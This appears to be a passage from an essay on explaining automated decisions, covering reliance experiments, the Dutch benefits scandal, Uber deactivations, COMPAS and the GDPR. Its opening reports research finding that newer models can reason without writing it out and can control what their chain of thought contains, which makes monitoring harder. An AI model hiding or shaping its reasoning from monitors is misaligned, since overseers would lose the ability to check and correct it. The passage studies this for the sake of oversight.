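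Late in 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported signs that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models that predict text better can also do more without written reasoning, and that some design changes also increase this ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models can both make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. They describe these two abilities as imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, but expect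 monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

These findings are about what models can do. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may still write out its real reasoning, as the eleven models tended to. But an institution that relies on the written reasoning has less assurance that it is accurate, because the model no longer needs it to reach the answer.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it, and monitoring improved in every case. Monitors also became better at predicting unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been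 degraded.

This would help someone predict what a model will do, but it would help an applicant less, because a reason can predict a decision without being its cause. Suppose a hiring model marked down everyone with a career gap and wrote "lacks recent experience" each time. The phrase would predict rejections well, but a carer who had since taken a part-time job would still not know that the gap had counted against them.

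A bank can test the reason a language model writes for refusing an application by changing details of the application and rerunning it, as with any other model. If debt was the reason, a lower debt should make refusal less likely, and a different name should make no difference. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the bank would have to run each version many times and compare the refusal rates. If the model refused the application in 80 runs out of 100 under one name and in 60 out of 100 under another, the name almost certainly mattered, whatever reasons the model had written.

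## Experiments and surveys with people who receive explanations

An explanation can be entirely faithful to a model and still fail to help the person who reads it. A loan officer might misunderstand it, or assume the score is sound because it comes with an explanation. Researchers have run many experiments on this with people acting as overseers. They have also asked people how they would feel about explanations of decisions about themselves.

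### Measuring reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overseers who follow wrong advice over-rely on the system, and those who ignore right advice under-rely on it. How often people agree with a system is a poor measure of reliance, because they might have reached the same answer alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, and count only the cases where the advice differs from that answer.

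Suppose a loan officer and a system disagree about 30 of 100 applications. The system is right about 20 of them and the officer about 10. After seeing the advice, the officer switches in 12 of the 20 cases and stands firm in 7 of the 10. The officer now has 19 of the 30 right, up from 10 without the system. But the system alone would have had 20. In general, the person improves on the system only if

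s × W > (1 − r) × R

Here W is the number of cases where the system is wrong and the person's first answer is right, and s is the share of these in which the person keeps that answer. R is the number of cases where the system is right and the person's first answer is wrong, and r is the share of these in which the person switches. In the example, the left side is 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the right side is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the officer corrects seven of the system's wrong decisions but overrides eight of its right ones.

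### Accurate advice without explanations

Two often-cited experiments offer some evidence that accurate advice can leave decisions no better or even make them worse, but this evidence is weaker than it appears from their headline numbers.

Schemmer and colleagues had 199 laypeople judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with a bonus for each correct answer. The system advising them was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half of the verdicts shown were wrong. Anyone who always followed the system would have scored 50%, so participants had good reason to be wary. The group that saw the verdicts without explanations judged 55.5% of the reviews correctly before the advice and 53.9% after it. Buijsman takes this as a case of people ignoring a system far better than they are, which overlooks how the reviews were selected.

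The experiment is better evidence of a different problem, which is that participants could barely tell good advice from bad. They switched from their first answer in about 30% of cases when the system was right and they were wrong, and in about 28% when the system was wrong and they were right. They had little basis for judging the advice, since they had practised on only two reviews and nobody had told them how accurate the system was.

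In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the recruiters did know how accurate their system was. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 applicants on mathematical ability alone. An international test of adult skills had measured the applicants' real ability. Some recruiters worked alone, and others received recommendations of varying quality. The figures below cover the last 32 applications, after a practice phase, and adjust for the recruiters' characteristics.

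| System's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

The paper's main claim is that recruiters did worse with the 85% system than with the 75% one. But their share of correct decisions was only one percentage point lower, a gap that chance would often produce. The difference is borderline significant only on a score that also counts how confident recruiters were. The evidence for a difference in time spent is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75% system spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those who worked alone, while those with the 85% system spent no longer. Dell'Acqua concludes that people stop paying attention when a system seems good enough.

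Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. Recruiters with the 85% system would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, and overruling it lowered their accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Even recruiters who knew that their system was almost never wrong overruled it often enough to get 15% of decisions wrong. Collins also points out that the instructions gave different accuracy figures and also described the better system as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well", so it is impossible to tell which difference changed the recruiters' behaviour. Collins doubts that the main result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

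The recruiters also had little chance to be useful, because they judged one skill from a short file and seldom had relevant information that the system lacked. The experiment therefore cannot show how well people oversee a system when they have information of their own, like the loan officer who knows about a pending house sale.

Telling people how accurate a system is seems to have only a slight effect on how often they agree with it. Buijsman describes a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people who were told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and people who were told 60% agreed 75% of the time. Training does not always help either. In a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, those who used the language model GPT-4 on a business problem gave answers 23% worse than those of colleagues without it, because the model missed some of the context.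 The consultants who had been briefly trained to use GPT-4 did worst.

The results of single experiments like these depend heavily on the task, so pooled results are more informative. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Working together improved performance where people were better than the AI and reduced it where the AI was better.

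*AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats the analysis with AI agents that find and add new experiments as they appear. By October 2026, it estimated the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations. The margins of error of the two estimates overlap, so this is not good evidence that the shortfall has grown, but the shortfall clearly persists when newer experiments are included.

The comparison with the better of the two is strict. The loan officer in the example fell short of it despite getting nine more decisions right with the system than without. It suits a bank that could let the system decide alone. If the law requires a person to make the decision, the bank should compare the officer's performance with and without the system.

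### Whether explanations help overseers

Seeing a system's reasons might help overseers who cannot tell its good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues gave half of their participants LIME explanations, which highlighted the words in a review that had influenced the system's verdict. The explanations reduced under-reliance. When the system was right and participants were wrong, those with explanations switched to its answer in 39% of cases, compared with 30% for those without. The explanations had no measurable effect on over-reliance. When the system was wrong and participants were right, those with explanations switched in 31% of cases, compared with 28% for those without, a difference that may be due to chance. Accuracy rose slightly with explanations, from 53.9% to 56.3%.

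Other experiments have found that explanations make people more likely to accept advice of any quality. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies where explanations appeared to help, the system had been much better at the task than the people, so anything that made people follow its advice more often would have improved their results. They therefore chose questions on which people and the system were about equally good. The 1,626 online workers in their study judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

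On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. Together they reached 89% when the system showed only a confidence score, and 88% when it also highlighted the words behind its answer. In the other tasks, people and system also did better together than either did alone, and adding explanations to a confidence score did not significantly improve the results. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because the system's mistakes there were obvious to most people.

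The participants' comments suggest a reason. Among those who had seen explanations and whose comments the researchers analysed, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% said they had used them to check the system's reasoning. Some used the highlighted words to avoid reading the whole review.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a 2024 study, found that explanations improved clinicians' accuracy, but the researchers showed them only correct advice. They acknowledge that wrong advice could have the opposite effect, which an experiment with only correct advice cannot detect.

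Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested how clinicians respond to wrong advice by giving them deliberately biased models. One model tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the models' predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

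Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and biased predictions with explanations lowered it by 9.1, a difference that may be due to chance. Clinicians ought to be suspicious of a model that highlights parts of an X-ray with no bearing on the lungs, but few seem to have been. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. The clinicians worked online from written cases and could not examine patients, so the trial may understate how often they would catch a mistake at the bedside.

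Similar explanations have added little even when the AI's advice was good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

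### Understanding a model and still missing its mistakes

Buijsman defends explanations against results like these. In many of the experiments, people who received explanations were no better at predicting what the system would do next. Buijsman concludes that the explanations had not made anyone understand the system, so we can learn little from the experiments about what real understanding would achieve.

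An older series of experiments casts doubt on this defence, because its participants did understand the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 laypeople to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, but only some people saw the formula, which used either two facts about the apartment or eight.

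People who could see the two-fact formula were the best at predicting its output. Yet on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact version, even though the two-fact formula's predictions were more accurate than their own. The formula gave far too high a price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high.

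The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. People who could see the formula also corrected mistakes better when they had made their own estimates first. Participants learned nothing more about the formula from either change. But those in the main experiments received a flat fee however carefully they looked, and professionals with more at stake might notice more.

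This complicates the case for interpretable models but does not refute it. The doctors who found the mistaken asthma pattern in the pneumonia model were studying the model before anyone used it on patients. The people pricing apartments were working through one case after another with the formula on the screen. An interpretable model may be most useful to someone who has time to look for its faults in advance, and much less useful to an official who has to decide many cases quickly.

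### Newer experiments with language models

Language models can explain their advice in fluent paragraphs instead of the highlighted words used in older explanations. The evidence so far suggests that these explanations make people more willing to follow the advice but no better at judging it.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study in which people thought aloud as they worked, followed by a large controlled experiment. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources and visible contradictions within the explanations of wrong answers were each associated with less reliance on wrong answers.

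*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the system combined several types of data into one recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each type. But people overruled wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If the advice is usually right, accepting it more often is enough to raise appropriate reliance overall.

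Explanations seem to help when they make it easier to check an answer than to take it on trust. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposed this after reviewing experiments in which explanations had rarely helped people and AI together outperform either one alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) similarly describes explanations as preventing blind acceptance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile. Buijsman cites two studies, from 2023 and 2025, in which explanations designed for easy checking reduced over-reliance and improved results.

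A loan officer has no way to check an explanation such as "debt lowered the score by 0.5". If the explanation is "the file shows a missed payment in March", the officer can compare it with the bank statement and see any mistake. The officer can check facts this way, but not the weight that the model gave them. Because language models sometimes invent sources, a reference is useful only to someone who checks it.

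Buijsman also describes a 2024 experiment by Spatola in which participants solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers either with or without explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, even after it began to make more mistakes. Explanations may work unusually well for puzzles because anyone who follows the steps can see whether they lead to the answer, whereas a prediction that someone will repay a loan has no such steps.

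Another approach is to make overseers think before they accept advice, for instance by having them give their own answer first. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that such measures can reduce over-reliance but that people like them less. They can also reduce reliance on good advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises a test of three measures for language models. Each measure reduced over-reliance in at least some versions, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and some participants became more confident after relying on the model inappropriately.

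Looking at the evidence may work better than reading the system's explanation of it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the explanations in their decisions tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. These correlations were fairly weak, and the causation may run the other way, since people who already distrust a system have more reason to check the evidence.

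Institutions should not choose explanations by asking staff which ones they like. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, some participants judging beer reviews saw explanations written by experts, which also gave reasons for the alternative answer when the system was unsure. Of these participants, 70% found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score, but they were not significantly more accurate. To find out whether explanations improve oversight, an institution has to include some wrong advice in the files and count how often people catch it.

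### What people want when a decision is about them

*Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger et al., 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants valued being able to understand how an AI system decides, especially when the stakes were high or the system was allocating something scarce. In those same situations, however, many preferred accuracy if they could not have both.

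The importance people place on explanations can depend on the decision being made. *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each made up of 18 members of the public who heard evidence and discussed it over five days before voting. The jurors compared three imaginary systems, which ranged from more accurate to easier to explain. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys with patients, but gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice.

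The jurors' reasons resemble the philosophers' arguments. Those who favoured explanations thought people could learn from them and improve their prospects, much as Vaassen wants for the student who hopes to work for the government. They also thought explanations would help people find and correct bias. A stroke patient mainly wants the right diagnosis and has little to gain from learning how to get a different one next time. This supports the suspicion that arguments from medicine do not apply well to jobs and courts. However, there were only 36 jurors, which is too few to represent a country, even after five days of discussion.

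Both studies asked people to assume that getting an explanation means accepting lower accuracy. That is often untrue for loan applications and benefit claims, so an institution cannot cite these results as public consent to unexplained decisions unless it has shown that it faces this trade-off. The participants were also choosing in advance and for people in general, and someone who has just lost a case may feel differently.

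*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. Participants gave all their answers on a seven-point scale.

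Confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to a feeling of respect.

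Receiving an explanation could be good for people's autonomy. An appeal costs money and brings months of worry, and someone who understands why they lost can drop a hopeless case and get on with their life. Feeling respected also matters on theories that value contestation as a form of respect.

But the same result could mean that explanations discourage people from defending themselves. A general explanation of how the AI works reduced the wish to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the specific recommendation, although it contained nothing about people's own cases. It might have given them a sound reason not to appeal, for example by showing that the system was very reliable. Or it might have worked like the empty excuse in the photocopier experiment. If so, any courteous explanation, even a false one, could lower a court's appeal rate.

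A fall in appeals does not show whether explanations inform people or only soothe them. Suppose 100 people lose in court, 80 rightly and 20 wrongly, and 60% of each group would appeal without an explanation. That makes 60 appeals, 12 of them justified. An explanation that only soothes people might reduce the rate to 45% in both groups, leaving 45 appeals, 9 of them justified. An explanation that informs people might reduce the rate to 30% among those who rightly lost and raise it to 80% among those who wrongly lost, leaving 40 appeals, 16 of them justified. Appeals fall further in the second case, but a higher court hears more of the wrongly decided cases.

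Researchers could tell the two kinds of explanation apart by putting a mistake into some of the hypothetical rulings, much as Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians predictions from biased models. An explanation that supports autonomy should make people who received a mistaken ruling more likely to appeal.

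## Cases of people judged by systems that could not be explained to them

Many people who have lost money, work or liberty after a computer scored them received no explanation. In the best-documented cases, someone could usually have explained the decision. Most of the systems were simpler than deep neural networks, and people got no explanation mainly because an institution kept the reasons secret or had never worked them out.

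### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for the poorest families. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later. During the 2010s the tax authority, which ran the scheme, accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, often because a signature was missing or they had not paid a small part of their own contribution, and demanded back everything it had paid them. The average demand was €27,500 to €30,000, according to a summary by the University of Antwerp. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes families who lost their homes, fell ill or broke up because of the debt.

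The tax authority used a risk-detection algorithm that discriminated, but the algorithm accounts for only part of the harm. Short accounts of the scandal usually give it much of the blame. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023), for example, describes an anti-fraud policy, based on such an algorithm, that wrongly treated about 26,000 people as deliberate fraudsters.

The "risk classification model" ran every month from April 2013 to November 2019. It scored new applications and changes to existing ones for the chance of an error, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior minister responsible for benefits, told parliament in a letter that staff gave the model a list of indicators and it repeatedly recalculated which of them best separated correct applications from incorrect ones. The official list,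 *Indicatoren gebruikt bij het risicoclassificatiemodel voor kinderopvangtoeslag door de jaren heen*, includes the distance from home to the childcare centre and the number of times the applicant had moved house.

The meaning of one indicator could also depend on another. Two people registered at an address could be a parent and child or two adults without children, and only the second is odd in a claim for childcare. The model therefore combined the number of residents with the number of children, and it linked all the other indicators in similar ways. As a result, the minister wrote, nobody could say how much any one indicator had affected the scores over time. Amnesty International describes a simpler model, in which each risk factor added points to a total. If the minister's account is right, the model's weights came from training and the effect of each input depended on the others. Both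 features help make deep neural networks hard to explain, though neither account describes such a network.

According to Amnesty International, officials had to review high-scoring applications without any information about why the scores were high. Parents who asked what was wrong with their application, or which document was missing, often got no answer. The officials who had checked the file could have told them, so the system's complexity does not explain why they refused to explain their own decision.

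The official study *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports that the model selected nearly 93,000 applications for checking, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit. Of the more than 80,000 people selected, about 5,500 are recognised victims of the scandal. If the estimate of 26,000 wrongly accused parents is right, the model selected at most about a fifth of them. (The estimate matches the number of childcare benefit applications only by coincidence.) Others came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childcare provider, and according to the minister's letter, those investigations did not use the model.

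The study also compared 1,200 applications that the model had selected with 1,200 that officials had selected in other ways, and found no sign that staff had treated the first group more harshly. For example, when parents had not fully answered a request for evidence about childcare benefit, staff sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases from the model and in 14 of 197 others. The agency's own staff went through the files, though two outside professors reviewed the design and results, and the comparison group for rent benefit proved unsuitable. Despite these weaknesses, the comparison suggests that once an official had opened a file, most of the harm came from the severity of the rules. Under one of the worst rules, which required no machine learning, if a parent labelled as a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authority presumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let the parent repay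 in instalments.

The model wronged people in how it selected them for checks. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The University of Antwerp describes a "twin test" in which the Dutch data protection authority compared two invented applicants, identical except for citizenship. The non-Dutch applicant got the higher risk score. The test worked even though nobody could rank the model's indicators, and the hospital in the hiring example could run the same test on the two-year career gap. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reported that low incomes also raised the score. In a later official analysis, *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, 23% of the selected applicants had a partner, against 86% in the comparison column, so much of the scrutiny fell on single parents.

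The scandal became public without any explanation of how the model worked. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, the wider public heard about it in 2018, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021, but the government did not publish the model until November 2021. The use of citizenship, however, came to light because a regulator examined the system itself and reported its findings in July 2020. The tax authority permanently stopped using the model that month.

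The government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000, but many waited years for it. The data protection authority fined the tax authority. A parliamentary inquiry later blamed the cabinet, parliament, the tax authority and the courts, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). Officials have concluded that they cannot reconstruct the model's selections, so someone it selected for a check in 2015 may never learn whether a Dutch citizen with the same file would have been left alone. An agency that keeps retraining a model must store each version and the data it used to be able to explain a decision years later.

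### Uber's deactivated drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber get their work through an app, and lose that income at once if Uber deactivates their account. The company's software tracked customer ratings and looked for signs of fraud, such as detours that inflated a fare or trips that a driver accepted without meaning to complete. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch data protection authority found that from 2018 to 2022 suspected fraud or low ratings led automatically to a temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings to a permanent one.

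A group of drivers went to court in Amsterdam after Uber dismissed them for fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, nobody from Uber had spoken to them or heard their side. Uber replied that a risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown these reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding an explanation, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

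The drivers' union ADCU reported in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had to disclose which factors its system considered and how heavily it weighed them overall, in enough detail for the drivers to understand why they had lost their work. Six months later, a lower court found that Uber had still not done so for two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. Faragher (2023) reported in *Uber fined after ‘robo-firing’ drivers* that the penalty had reached €584,000 and was growing by €4,000 a day.

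The other route began in France, where the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French regulator in 2020 on behalf of 171 drivers. Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, so the Dutch authority took over the investigation. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824.99 million for blocking drivers without any human involvement in the decision and for telling them too little about it. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025. The authority says that Uber has since stopped the practice.

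Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. The authority has not published its own count, so the size of the fine does not reliably indicate how many people lost work.

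Uber's decisions were opaque because of secrecy and because nobody in the process had the job of listening to drivers. Nothing in the findings suggests that Uber was unable to explain the decisions. It could state in one sentence a rule that removes drivers whose average rating stays below some number. Detecting a suspicious detour takes more computation, but Uber could still tell the driver the date of the trip and the route it expected. The driver could then point out, for example, that a road was closed.

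Another dispute at the same company did involve a neural network. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in England, lost access to the app in 2021 after software repeatedly failed to match his selfies to the photograph on his account. The company told him there had been "continued mismatches". He brought a discrimination claim with support from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission and the ADCU, and Uber settled it in 2024. Uber maintained that its checks included human review.

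Software that compares faces relies on deep networks, and probably no engineer could have said exactly why this program kept rejecting his face. But he only needed someone to compare the two photographs, which takes a few seconds. When people can check a network's output directly, a prompt second look can correct a mistake without any explanation. A refused borrower does not have that remedy, because nobody can check directly whether they would have repaid the loan.

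### Scores for teachers, defendants and patients in the United States

In 2007 the public schools of Washington, DC set out to identify ineffective teachers with a scoring system called IMPACT. *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) reports that the city fired roughly the bottom 2% of teachers by score in 2010 and the bottom 5% in 2011. Much of the score came from a value-added model, a statistical method that predicts pupils' annual test scores and attributes any difference between the predicted and actual scores to their teacher. If a class is predicted to average 60 and averages 57, the teacher gets −3, whether the cause was poor teaching or several pupils being homeless that year.

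Rubel and colleagues argue that the scores were too unreliable to be used this way. They cite the American Statistical Association, which found that teachers account for about 1 to 14% of the variation in test scores and that large margins of error make rankings unstable. They also note that IMPACT rated fewer teachers as high performing in the city's poorest ward than in its richest. That alone proves little, since the better teachers may have chosen the richer schools. The margins of error are a more serious problem, because a teacher could fall into the bottom 5% largely by chance.

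A value-added model uses ordinary statistics, and an expert with the data can explain it. An explanation would have given the teachers who lost their jobs an excellent argument against their dismissals, but it would not have made the dismissals fair. Rubel and colleagues hold that people are wronged when they are subjected to a system they could not reasonably endorse, and a teacher has good reason not to endorse being judged on the poverty of a neighbourhood.

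Teachers in Houston, Texas, were evaluated using scores that nobody they could ask understood. The school district bought the scores from the software company SAS, which treated its method as a trade secret and did not disclose it even to the district. The teachers' union sued. Its expert had far more access to the program than any teacher did, but still could not reproduce the scores. The district also refused to correct individual scores because changing one would change everyone else's. In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' claim of unfair procedure could go to trial. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

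A court was more accepting of secrecy in *State v. Loomis*, a criminal case. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, after noting among other things that the COMPAS software rated him a high risk. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the rating, because the company that sold COMPAS would not reveal how it weighed his answers. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the information behind the rating, and that the rating was not the only basis for the sentence. But it required that judges receive a written warning about the tool's secrecy and other limits.

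The court's first reason covers only errors in the data. Loomis could have found a false entry, such as somebody else's conviction, but he could not have argued that the tool gave too much weight to a true one. Rudin and colleagues later matched COMPAS's accuracy with three short rules that anyone can read, so accuracy did not require secrecy.

Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours of home care Arkansas would fund for disabled and older people. The state then adopted an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a questionnaire and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who assessed her could not tell her why. *The Black Box Has Dark Corners*, an article on the risks of neural networks, cites the Arkansas cuts and notes that most of the people affected could not find out the reason,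 although the algorithm was a set of fixed rules rather than a neural network. A programming mistake came to light only after a legal aid organisation sued and lawyers questioned the people behind the software, which had handled cerebral palsy and diabetes incorrectly. A state court stopped the system in 2018 because the state had not given the public proper notice before introducing it.

Houston's scores and the COMPAS rating were opaque because of secrecy. In Arkansas, the rules were available to anyone who knew how to read them, and officials had relied on them without checking that the software followed them. Somebody could have explained all three systems, so they are strong evidence about how institutions behave but weak evidence about deep networks.

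### An explainable system in Amsterdam

The city of Amsterdam tried to build a more open and more carefully tested system. Smart Check scored welfare applications to help decide which ones staff should investigate. The city chose a type of model that gives each input its own readable curve, much like the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built. The model used 15 characteristics and left out nationality and gender. The city also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, and tested the model for bias before using it on anyone.

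*MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in a joint 2025 investigation that the first version of the city's model wrongly flagged immigrants more often than people with a Dutch background. Engineers largely removed that difference by changing how much each past case counted in the training data. In a live trial in 2023, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It also flagged more people than the city's staff did, but was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the model that year.

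Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*, lists Amsterdam's system among recent ones that failed to meet standards of fairness and transparency. However, the system was transparent, since its builders could say which characteristics had raised a person's score, but it was still no fairer or more useful than the staff. The builders found this out by counting wrong flags in each group. Krishnan and Taylor recommend this sort of testing in place of explanations, and it would have worked equally well on an opaque model.

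Readable curves can show that a model relies on the number of addresses someone has had, but not whether this will burden women more than men next year, because that depends on who applies. The council of welfare recipients objected, more fundamentally, to treating applicants as suspects at all. Explaining the scores could not answer that objection, and Pamuk would say the city's goal was the right thing to argue about.

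Amsterdam's model failed its trial, but the city noticed within months and stopped using it, while the Dutch tax authority ran its model for more than six years. Openness about the system probably helped, since it gave outsiders something definite to criticise. Amsterdam also had a way to find out whether the system worked, and was willing to act on the result.

### What known cases leave out

These cases became known because somebody had the means to pursue them. A human rights organisation backed the French drivers, a union backed the Houston teachers, and free lawyers represented the Arkansas patients. People without such help may never learn that they have grounds for complaint. In a 2026 survey by the Dutch data protection authority, mentioned by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents did not know that they had a right to human intervention when an automated system decides about them.

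Known cases can therefore show that something happens, but not how often. One case is enough to show that a company may describe a symbolic check as human review, or that a state may run faulty software for two years without noticing. Such cases cannot give an error rate, because nobody has counted the good decisions or the undiscovered mistakes. The Dutch figures come closest to a full count, but they are hard to interpret. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the applications that the model selected, yet people lodged only about 3,700 objections to nearly 93,000 selections. Perhaps most of the corrections were right, or perhaps parents who could not find out what they had done wrong saw no way to object.

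It is also hard to know what an explanation would have changed. A Dutch parent who learned that a signature was missing could have supplied it, but under the rules of the time the authority might still have demanded the money back, whereas an Arkansas patient who learned that the software did not account for cerebral palsy would almost certainly have got the hours back.

Few of the well-known cases involve deep networks, partly because public agencies mostly used simpler systems when these cases arose. But opacity also keeps cases from being found. Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 1,000 people. The first gives accurate reasons, and 100 applicants recognise a mistake and complain. The second uses a network that nobody can explain, and only 5 applicants happen to discover that something went wrong. A comparison based on known cases would make the second lender look twenty times safer.

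## Right-to-explanation laws and how courts have applied them

A lender that uses an unexplainable network would face more complaints if the people it refused could demand reasons. Several laws give people this kind of right. The most heavily litigated is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether it contained a right to explanation.

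### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them to a similar degree. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly agrees. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

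Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require organisations to inform people when obtaining their data, whether from them or from another source. Article 15 lets people request information. For decisions covered by Article 22, all three articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of a particular decision, and it is part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the regulation but is not legally binding on its own.

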